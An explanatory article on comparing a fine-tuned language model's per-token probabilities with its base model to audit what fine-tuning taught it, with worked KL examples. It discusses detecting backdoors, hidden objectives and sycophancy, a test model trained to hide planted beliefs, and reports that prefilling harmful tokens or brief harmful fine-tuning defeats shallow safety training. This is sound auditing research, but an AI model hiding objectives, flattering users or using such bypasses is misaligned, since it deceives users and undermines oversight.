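# Per-token divergence from the base model as a tool for auditing fine-tuning

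## What a per-token comparison measures

Per-token divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved a language model's predictions at each token. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as a unit. An auditor runs the fine-tuned model and a reference model, usually the checkpoint where fine-tuning began, on the same text. At each position in the text, the auditor compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token.

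Suppose a company fine-tunes a published model and says it did so only to improve answers on tax law. An auditor wants to know what else the model learned. Test conversations may never reveal a behaviour that appears only in rare situations, unless someone thinks to test for it. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diff Mining* that comparing the model with its predecessor narrows the search. Fine-tuning takes a small fraction of the computation of the original training, so they expect it mostly to reweight behaviours the model already had. If they are right, the change should be easier to understand than either model as a whole. Such comparisons are called model diffing. Some methods compare the models' internal activations, using tools such as crosscoders, but a per-token comparison needs only the output probabilities.

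Auditors worry especially that fine-tuning will teach a model backdoors, hidden objectives or sycophancy. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A hidden objective is a goal or preference that the model does not disclose when asked. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is more mundane and can arise without anyone intending it.

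To test an audit method, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they train some on purpose. They call these models model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Kocher and colleagues use one trained on generated documents full of false advice on baking cakes, such as using frozen butter and an oven at 450 degrees. A method that fails to detect the effects of this training is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

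### From scores to probabilities

A language model does one thing repeatedly: given a context x, it predicts the next token. It first computes a raw score, the logit z(v | x), for every token v in its vocabulary, which typically holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

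P(v | x) = exp z(v | x) / Σ exp z(u | x), summed over all tokens u.

A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution, the token is added to the context, and the process repeats. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that the logits are the log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token, so adding 5 to every logit changes no probability.

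Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the logits. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in a set of example responses. Reinforcement learning has the model generate responses, scores them with a reward, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either method can use low-rank adapters, which take fewer computing resources because training keeps the original weights fixed and adjusts only a small set of added matrices. All of these methods change the next-token probabilities, so the same measurement applies to each.

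The auditor needs token probabilities from both models. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), which is about detecting the documents a model trained on, has the same requirement. It argues that this is realistic because organisations often fine-tune a public model on private data, and the public model stays available for querying. The auditor can get the probabilities from a scoring interface or by running a copy of the model.

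### The log-ratio and its average

Write F for the fine-tuned model's probabilities and R for the reference model's. The log-ratio of a token v in context x is

L(v | x) = log F(v | x) − log R(v | x),

with natural logarithms throughout. Zero means no change, 0.69 means that the token's probability doubled, and 2.30 means that it rose tenfold. Negative values mark tokens that became less likely. Both models must receive the same context. Under that condition, as *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a method for finding poisoned tasks in a model's training, puts it, any difference between the two distributions comes from fine-tuning. (It also has to be the right reference model, of course.)

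The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Its log-ratio is therefore a sum:

L(y | x) = L(y₁ | x) + L(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + L(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁).

The sum of the per-token log-probability differences is the log-likelihood ratio of the text, which measures how much more likely the fine-tuned model is to produce the response than the reference model. Changes to individual tokens can cancel out in this sum. For example, if training made one token ten times more likely and thirty-one others about 7 per cent less likely, the sum would be almost zero, and only the per-token differences would show the changes.

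KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio when the fine-tuned model draws the tokens. At a single context it is

KL(F‖R) = Σ F(v | x) · L(v | x), summed over all tokens v,

and the unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, although individual log-ratios can have either sign. For whole responses the average runs over every text the model could write. There are infinitely many of those, so in practice one has to sample.

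The obvious way to estimate the KL divergence from the base model is to sample responses from the fine-tuned model and average their log-ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) propose a better one. They still sample responses, but they compute the divergence at each position exactly, over the full vocabulary, and then add up the positions. They prove that this estimate is also right on average and never has a higher variance. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews, it gave the steadiest estimates of those they tried. The method works because the divergence between two distributions over texts is exactly the sum of the per-position divergences, averaged over the contexts that the fine-tuned model reaches.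 An auditor who works token by token can therefore recover the total divergence and also see which positions it comes from.

KL(F‖R) averages over what the fine-tuned model writes, so it grows when training has added something that is unlikely under the reference model. KL(R‖F) averages over what the reference model writes, so it grows when training has taken something away. For example, suppose the reference model opens with a refusal 30 per cent of the time on some prompt, and training cuts that to 0.1 per cent and raises the probability of every other token in proportion. KL(F‖R) is then about 0.35 nats and KL(R‖F) about 1.46, so an auditor looking for lost refusals would do better with KL(R‖F). The names "forward" and "reverse" are used inconsistently. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(F‖R) forward KL, while *Future-KL Regularized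 GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, calls it reverse KL. It is therefore safer to write out which model comes first.

*Localize-and-Detect* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each model's KL divergence from an equal mixture of the two. This measure is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose, and it cannot exceed about 0.69 nats.

### A three-token example

Suppose a user has asked for an opinion on an essay, and the response so far is "Your essay is". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that only three tokens can come next. The figures are invented.

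| Next token | Reference | Fine-tuned | Log-ratio | Term in KL(F‖R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.07 | −0.048 |
| fine | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.037 |
| brilliant | 0.01 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.230 |

The last column adds up to about 0.145 nats. (In the other direction the divergence is about 0.072, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.023.) The main change is in the row for "brilliant", which has become ten times as likely, with the added probability coming from the two sober words.

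Somebody reading ordinary outputs would see little of this. "Good" is still the most likely token, so under greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, both models write the same word. Sampling does not necessarily help. Nucleus sampling, which Aboulalaâ describes as the default in deployed conversational systems, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. At a threshold of 0.9, "good" and "fine" already fill the set, so the fine-tuned model never writes "brilliant" at this point. An interface that returned only the top two probabilities would also leave out "brilliant".

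With plain sampling, "brilliant" does appear, on average in one draw out of ten. An auditor who drew ten tokens here and averaged their log-ratios would still get a negative estimate of the divergence whenever none of them was "brilliant", which happens about 35 per cent of the time. Summing over the three rows, a small example of Amini and colleagues' improvement, gives 0.145 every time.

The advantage of comparing log-probabilities over counting outputs grows as the behaviour gets rarer. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit of whether a firm has used private documents in reinforcement learning. The auditors plant documents meant to teach the model a faint, recognisable habit, then compare the log-probability of the telltale phrase with and without its trigger. They chose this over counting how often the phrase appears because the planted effects are weak by design, and counting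 would take many samples per query.

Large changes in rare tokens can have little effect on KL divergence. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Its log-ratio is 4.6, twice that of "brilliant", but it adds less than 0.0005 nats to KL(F‖R) because the fine-tuned model still rarely writes it. KL divergence measures how much the model's typical text has changed. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour should also check the individual log-ratios, which are a better guide, although a large ratio between two tiny probabilities can be noise.

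### Logit differences

Several methods subtract logits instead of log-probabilities. Kocher and colleagues do so, for example, and require the two models to share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so that each score has a counterpart. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula for each model and subtracting gives

z_F(v | x) − z_R(v | x) = L(v | x) + C(x),

where C(x) is the difference between the logarithms of the two softmax totals. It depends on the context and not on the token. Within one context, then, logit differences and log-ratios put the tokens in the same order. The constant also vanishes in any later softmax, which is why methods that amplify the difference while the model writes can work with raw logits.

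This agreement does not hold across contexts. If C(x) is −3 in the essay example, the logit differences are −3.07 for "good", −3.15 for "fine" and −0.70 for "brilliant". The order is right, but all three are negative, even though "brilliant" became ten times as likely. In another context where training changed nothing and C(x) is zero, every logit difference is zero. A single list covering both contexts would therefore rank "brilliant" below tokens whose probabilities did not change.

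C(x) does not affect Kocher and colleagues' main procedure, which picks the most-raised tokens separately in each context and then counts how often each token makes the list. As they note, the procedure would work equally well with log-probabilities. Averages need more care. For a version of their cake-baking model, they report a mean logit difference of 2.94 for "cake" and 0.67 for "Applied" over the same 30,000 contexts. Both numbers include the average of C(x), so neither is a change in probability, and the 0.67 does not show whether "Applied" became more likely. The constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference of 2.27 means that training raised the probability of "cake" relative to "Applied" by a factor of almost ten, as a geometric average over the contexts. An auditor with full logits from both models can avoid the problem by converting to log-probabilities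 before comparing contexts.

### Rewards in the log-ratio

For models trained by reinforcement learning, the log-ratio has a further meaning. Zeng and colleagues set out the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times KL(F‖R), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The best possible solution has a closed form:

F(y | x) = R(y | x) · exp(reward(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

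where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

L(y | x) = reward(x, y) / β − log Z(x).

There is again a constant that depends only on the context, here the prompt, and it cancels when an auditor compares two responses to the same prompt. With β at 0.1, a response whose log-ratio is 2.30 higher than another's received 0.23 more reward. An auditor who does not know β can still rank the responses by how much training rewarded them, whatever the developer says it was rewarding. The ranking is approximate because real training only approaches the best solution, and the auditor's reference model has to be the one used in the penalty.

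*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes reward models built directly on this relation. They consist only of the log-likelihood ratio against the starting model, which users split into a reward for each token. The paper also warns of a mismatch when the ratio is trained on whole responses but applied to unfinished ones. An audit needs similar caution because, at the training optimum, a single token's log-ratio reflects the rewards of all the responses that could follow it, compared with the rewards of those that were possible before it. "Brilliant" may have risen because the word itself earned a higher reward, or because the kind of response that tends to begin that way did.

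## What ordinary fine-tuning looks like token by token

Harmless fine-tuning also changes token probabilities, so an auditor has to know what ordinary changes look like before calling any of them suspicious. The most detailed measurements come from models trained to reason. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compares Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one using a recipe called DAPO and the other a recipe called SimpleRL. In this training, a program checks each answer, usually to a mathematics problem, and rewards the correct ones.

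Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. At each position, the researchers computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distributions of the trained model and the base model, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two. Unlike KL divergence, this measure stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. Zero probabilities occur here because the researchers first cut each distribution to the most likely tokens that together reach 70 per cent, as was done when sampling the responses. This cut can mislead an auditor. In the essay example above, it removes "brilliant" from both models' distributions, yet the divergence rises from 0.02 to 0.11, all of it from the balance between "good" and "fine". Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement without the cut, and the overall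 pattern stayed the same.

Divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of token positions under DAPO and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL. DAPO changes more positions because it lets a token's probability rise further in one update and has no KL penalty. On average, divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. The pattern in individual responses was much more erratic.

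The changed positions contained common function words, words used in reasoning and fragments of equations. Numerals and operators mostly did not change. But the same word can change in one context and not in another, so a list of changed words is a poor guide. For example, "the" was among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences hardly changed.

Training rarely made an unlikely token the most likely one. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO, and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. At those positions, only about 5 per cent of DAPO's most likely tokens had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. An auditor would therefore not normally find many tokens that went from almost impossible to most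 likely in a model trained this way.

### Swapping tokens between the models

Changes to only a few tokens can still be important. To test this, Meng and colleagues generated text with one model and sampled the next token from the other wherever the divergence passed a threshold. The results for AIME 2024 are below, and the counts exclude swaps where both models picked the same token.

| Main writer | Tokens taken from | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
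|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's gain, or to remove it. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. Most of the swapped tokens also looked interchangeable to a human reader, which makes it hard for auditors to tell from a list of changed tokens which ones matter.

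Another paper from the same Alibaba team, *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), compared ways of choosing which tokens to swap. The best method replaced the base model's token whenever its log-ratio was strongly negative, and it matched the trained model's accuracy after replacing about 10 per cent of tokens. Choosing positions by KL divergence took clearly more replacements, and choosing by the base model's uncertainty took even more. This makes sense because KL divergence can be high where the models disagree even if the base model has already drawn the token that training favours. Only the signed log-ratio of the drawn token can show whether it has.

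The paper also explains why so few positions change. When training pushes on a token of probability p, its push on the logits is proportional to 1 − p. Other things being equal, a token at 99 per cent gets a fiftieth of the push that a token at 50 per cent gets. The model is nearly certain of many tokens in a calculation, so training changes them very little.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same factor of 1 − p, but it trains on text from another source, to which the model often assigns low probability. It should therefore change more positions, and it does. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. The divergence was higher across the whole response than under DAPO, and training more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. A density of changes that would be unusual after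 reinforcement learning may be normal after supervised fine-tuning, so an auditor's baseline should come from the same kind of training, ideally from a harmless control model.

### Earlier findings on chat and safety training

The idea that fine-tuning changes few tokens comes from work on chat models. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Llama-2 answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely token, and checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked 77.7 per cent of them first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. Across three pairs of base and tuned models with 7 billion parameters, only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly words that express style or caution, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". The base and tuned models' predictions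 also became more similar as a response went on.

Lin and colleagues took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge in pretraining and that later tuning mainly teaches it a format. The measurement has held up well. *Nudging* (2024) ran a similar analysis on larger models, including Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and found that tuned models depart from their base mostly where the base is unsure. (Ranks are a coarse measure, though. "Brilliant" could go from 1 to 10 per cent without changing any of these counts.)

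The conclusion that tuning teaches only style is less well supported. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that style and formatting stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) similarly found that in a small model, a little supervised training taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. Style can also affect whether an answer is correct. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), opening with "To find" led a base model to answer step by step, and such answers were more often correct.

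Part of the dispute was over words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained model. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. On this reading, tuning can greatly change what a model does while adding very little information, as the token swaps also suggest.

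The divergence caused by safety training was even more lopsided. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer from a jailbroken model, then measured the KL divergence between safety-trained models and their base models along those answers. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was far higher in the first few tokens than later. Refusals begin in those first tokens, and Llama-2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases. When the researchers forced the Llama-2 base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent.

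Qi and colleagues think this pattern arises because training rarely covers what the model should do after it has started to comply. People who write example refusals refuse from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it isn't penalized for what it would write there. Because the protection was concentrated in the first tokens, starting the response with a few harmful tokens raised the rate of harmful completions from near zero to over 50 per cent. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised it from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six updates, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens.

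Later researchers treated this as a defect and tried to fix it, so we can no longer assume that the divergence peaks early. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, with much of the gain far into the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for reasoning models, keeps the divergence high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess a request before answering, and the divergence peaks near the token that records its decision. Even in models whose safety training looks shallow from their outputs, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found an internal signal of harmfulness that grew clearer as a harmful response continued.

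### Why a log-ratio can carry an objective

These patterns concern where training changed a model. Under some conditions the log-ratio also shows what the training rewarded. The previous section gave the formula for the best solution under a KL penalty. It takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt x, the quantity that training maximises is

J(F) = Σ F(y | x) · reward(x, y) − β Σ F(y | x) · log [F(y | x) / R(y | x)],

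summed over all responses y. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(F) = −β Σ F(y | x) · log { F(y | x) / [R(y | x) · exp(reward(x, y) / β)] }.

The expression in square brackets is the reference model's probability, reweighted by the reward. These weights do not add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z(x), and call the resulting distribution F*. Then

J(F) = β log Z(x) − β KL(F‖F*).

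The first term does not depend on F, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best model is F*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the formula for the reward. This gives the relation stated earlier, that β times a response's log-ratio equals its reward minus β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is constant for a given prompt.

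Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one plain and one flattering, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent. If β is 0.1 and the rewards are 0 for the plain response and 0.2 for the flattering one, the optimal model flatters 45 per cent of the time. The log-ratios are −0.49 for the plain response and 1.51 for the flattering one. Their difference of 2, multiplied by β, equals the difference in reward of 0.2.

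An auditor can rely on this only under four conditions:

- Training has come close to the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations of this objective. DAPO drops the penalty altogether, so the formula does not apply to it. (Its model still stayed close to the base at most positions, so sparse changes are no proof of a penalty.)
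- The reference is the model in the penalty. Usually that is a model which has already had supervised fine-tuning. Against the original pretrained model, the log-ratio is the sum of what both stages did.
- The log-ratio covers the whole response, because the reward does.
- The responses being compared answer the same prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt the reference model already flatters half the time. With the same rewards, the flattering response now has a log-ratio of only 0.57, although training rewarded it just as much.

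The last condition also limits what anyone can recover. If a developer adds the same bonus to every response to a prompt, the optimal model does not change, so nobody can recover the bonus from it.

Rafailov and colleagues used the relation to build direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that adjusts a model until its log-ratios rank preferred responses above rejected ones. The log-ratio is then the learned reward by construction, so researchers can test how well it works as one. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that on unfamiliar data it was 3 per cent less accurate on average than separately trained reward models, and 7 per cent less accurate at worst. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness to a reliance on particular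 tokens. Raising the reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. An auditor should therefore try several wordings before concluding that training did not favour some idea.

Razin and colleagues also trained a small model on a graph puzzle until its log-ratio was higher for the correct solution than for a wrong one in 99.3 per cent of test cases, yet the model generated no correct solutions. This result is more encouraging for audits because it shows that log-ratios can reveal a preference that ordinary sampling would be unlikely to show, however many samples were drawn.

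### Supervised fine-tuning and single tokens

Plain supervised fine-tuning does not maximise a reward. At best, the model learns to imitate the distribution of its training examples, D, and the log-ratio becomes log D − log R, which measures how much more often the writers of the examples used some wording than the reference model did. If they began with "Certainly" more often than the reference model does, that word gets a high log-ratio whether or not anybody wanted it. But if the examples are the reference model's own responses, weighted in proportion to exp(reward/β), then D is F* and the relation between log-ratio and reward holds again.

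*From r to Q∗* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that every language model is optimal for some reward on tokens. One such reward can always be defined as β times the log-ratio. Because this holds for every model, a model's being optimal for such a reward is not evidence that the training pursued it.

The same paper gives the exact relation for a single token v at the optimum:

β · L(v | x) = reward(v) + V(after v) − V(before v),

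where V is the value of a position, a measure of the reward still to come. Over a whole response the values cancel, except for the one at the prompt, which is β log Z(x). For one token they do not. Suppose the flattering response in the first example begins with "Great", the plain one with "Your", and each can continue in only one way. "Great" then carries the entire log-ratio of 1.51, and every later token has zero, even if the reward arrives only at the end and is for something in the last sentence. High divergence at the start of a response may often mean just this, that the first words settle which kind of response will follow.

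Single tokens can still be informative. Rafailov and Hejna's group trained a model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The token scores flagged both errors and changed little elsewhere, although the training had only compared whole summaries. The group presents this as a qualitative example and calls for larger tests.

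## Choosing the reference model and the text

A log-ratio compares two models in one context, so it depends on the auditor's choice of reference model and text. A poor choice of either can hide a real change or make one appear that the fine-tuning did not cause.

### The reference model

The best reference is usually the exact checkpoint where fine-tuning began, because then nothing else separates the two models. Any other reference adds the effects of other training. If fine-tuning began from a chat model R, for example, the log-ratio against the original pretrained model P also includes the effect of the chat training:

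log [F(v | x) / P(v | x)] = log [F(v | x) / R(v | x)] + log [R(v | x) / P(v | x)].

The last term can be much larger than the term the auditor wants, and can also cancel it out. If chat training cut the probability of "brilliant" from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and fine-tuning then raised it back to 10 per cent, the log-ratio is 2.30 against R and zero against P.

Something like this may have happened in experiments by Kocher and colleagues. When they mixed general pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, the tokens that became more likely than under the chat model often included pornographic ones. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that chat training had suppressed these tokens and more pretraining text brought them back. If so, part of the rise would disappear when measured against the pretrained model. An auditor with both references can therefore distinguish new behaviour from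 behaviour that earlier training had removed and fine-tuning restored.

If only the pretrained model is available, it can still work as a reference when the fine-tuning was narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), though they compared the models' internal activations rather than their token probabilities. They had a language-model agent use the differences to identify the topic of models trained on documents full of false facts. The agent's grades did not differ significantly when the pretrained model was the reference, although the trace was weaker. The researchers warn that the traces in such test models are probably much stronger than those left by realistic training. They found few or no traces of ordinary chat training. A preference learned from varied data could easily be obscured by the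 effects of chat training.

Developers can also use snapshots saved during training as the reference model. This helps show when a behaviour appeared, but anything the model learned before the snapshot is in both models and cancels out. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a small open model before reinforcement learning with snapshots from 5 and 30 per cent of the way through. The paper notes that the difference in logits grows as training goes on, so two snapshots close together give a weak signal. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also lists comparisons of this kind where it covers changes during training. Outside auditors can make them only if the developer shares its snapshots.

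Users and regulators may care more about what changed since the previous release. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that comparing releases could have flagged the overly sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o before it reached the public. But this comparison misses faults that both releases share, and it also picks up everything else the developer changed, from new data to a new writing style.

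A reference model from another family adds the most differences unrelated to fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder, a small network trained on both models' activations to separate shared features from those found in only one. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. In another pair, they found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. These differences are worth knowing about, but they do not show what any particular round of fine-tuning taught a model.

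If the developer does not say which checkpoint it started from, an auditor can measure the divergence from several candidates on ordinary text. Fine-tuning often leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged at most positions, so the true starting point should usually give the smallest divergence. If no earlier model is available, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports some success with a reference made by prompting.

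### Differences that fine-tuning did not cause

Token-by-token comparison needs a shared tokenizer. If one model treats "brilliant" as a single token and another splits it into "brilli" and "ant", the second model's probability for "brilli" also covers "brilliance", so the two probabilities do not measure the same thing. The auditor can still compare the total log-probability of a passage, but loses the per-token detail. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided this problem by matching stretches of text instead of single tokens. Kocher and colleagues think the same idea might work for logits, if someone also found a way to align the two vocabularies.

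Chat templates, which add markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, cause a less obvious mismatch. If the auditor uses a template for the fine-tuned model but gives the reference plain text, the log-ratios include the effect of the markers. Using the same template for both does not always help, because a pretrained model may have rarely seen the markers, so its predictions after them may mean little. The safest approach is to tokenize each text once, feed the identical sequence to both models, and repeat the comparison without markers if the reference is a pretrained model.

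The log-probabilities an API returns can also vary between identical requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and got slightly different log-probabilities each time. A server processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different hardware.

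Such errors matter because vocabularies are large. Suppose noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every log-ratio, and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. The hundred largest errors in any one context will then all be above about 0.3, so a list of the hundred most-raised tokens will look meaningful even if nothing has changed. Random errors mostly average out over many contexts. Errors from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, may not, because the model uses the same rounded weights in every context. Chauvin and colleagues name quantization as a likely cause of changes in commercial services but did not test this. An auditor should run both models at the same precision. If that is impossible, comparing the reference with a quantized copy of itself will show which differences come from the rounding.

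Running one's own copy of the reference is also safer than querying a commercial endpoint, because the provider may change the model. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with published weights. None of the four providers they are known to have contacted gave any details. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but were assigned to different tokens, probably because the tokenizer had changed.

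### The text

The simplest option is general web text. The auditor can score it with one pass through each model, without generating any text. Kocher and colleagues normally use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web documents, while Minder and colleagues use the first five tokens of 10,000. Web text works well on narrowly trained models because their predictions shift even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

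Web text works less well when a behaviour depends on the context. Kocher and colleagues examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models (which score answers during training) and then to hide them. When Kocher's team ran Diff Mining, their counting method, on web text, the list of raised tokens included "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "atomic", which all match planted beliefs, but not "color" or "odds".

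On multilingual text, "color" came first, at 16.8 per cent of positions, and the list also contained "verde", "violet", "rosa" and "beige". One of the planted beliefs is that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word. Spanish text alone also brought up colour words. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared at 14.5 per cent of positions, along with "probability" and "chances". These match a planted belief about writing probabilities as odds. It makes sense that English web pages did not reveal a preference that applies only to Spanish. (The trace there may have been faint rather than absent. A looser way of counting, for which Kocher and colleagues do not name the text, also found "Spanish" and "color".)

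Changing the text also makes some tokens less prominent. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, fell from 14.9 per cent of positions on web text to 6.3 per cent on the mathematics problems, and was not among the top hundred tokens on the multilingual text. Replacing web text with more specialised text is therefore a mistake. Kocher and colleagues recommend a varied collection, plus text on any topic the auditor already suspects. The auditor still has to think of including Spanish but does not have to guess that the problem involves colours, so this is much easier than writing the right test question.

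Chat prompts are better than web text for auditing how a model behaves towards users. An auditor looking for sycophancy wants positions where a user has just asked for an opinion, and random web pages contain few of those. Goodfire took its prompts for one experiment from LMSys, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on equal parts web text and chat.

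Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, went to the other extreme and gave the models almost no text. They used five openings, an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It", without a chat template. They argue that a template pushes the model towards helpful, on-topic answers, and that fine-tuning has more influence after a vague opening because the reference model's predictions are very uncertain there. A great advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know what the fine-tuning was about. But the main test models were trained on documents, which plain text resembles, so the approach may do less well on models trained on conversations. It also seems a poor way to find something like the colour preference, since an opening like "The" is unlikely to lead to Spanish text.

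The auditor can also have one of the models write the text, but the choice of model affects which changes the audit can find. In the essay example, about 10 of 1,000 responses from the reference model use the word "brilliant", compared with about 100 from the fine-tuned model. If the auditor has both models' full next-token probabilities, the reference model's responses are enough to show that "brilliant" has become more likely. However, they will rarely show what the fine-tuned model says next, which might be that the essay needs no more work. If a behaviour begins with several unlikely tokens in a row, the reference model's responses may never reach it.

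Conversely, text sampled from the fine-tuned model can miss behavior that training removed. In the earlier refusal example, about 300 of 1,000 responses from the reference model begin with a refusal, compared with about one in 1,000 from the fine-tuned model. An auditor who read only the fine-tuned model's responses would see almost none of the explanations and warnings that used to follow a refusal. It is best to sample from both models. Even then, some contexts need text from another source, which is why Qi and colleagues measured how safety training changed a model's predictions along harmful answers that a jailbroken model had written.

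### Access

With full logits from both models, the auditor can compute the log-ratio of every possible next token and the exact divergence at each position. Some interfaces only score text that the user supplies, which is enough to compute the log-ratio of the whole text and of each token in it, but not to see which other tokens became more likely. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* notes that some statistics used to detect training documents also need the full next-token distribution.

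Commercial services usually offer less. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested 710 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. Only 23 per cent returned log-probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens. These lists can still put a bound on how much a token's probability has changed. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a token a probability of 2 per cent, and the token is missing from the reference's top twenty, where the last entry has 0.1 per cent. The reference must give the token 0.1 per cent or less, so the log-ratio is at least 3.0. The lists give no such bound for a token missing from both. Kocher and colleagues think their method could work in a limited way with such lists, but Brzozowski and colleagues rule this out for theirs.

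Short lists of log-probabilities are much better at showing that a model has changed than at showing how. Chauvin and colleagues compared the average log-probabilities of a single output token across 290 slightly altered models. Their test scored 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a test based on sampled responses scored 0.67. Their test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although low-rank adapters were much harder to detect. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new server software.

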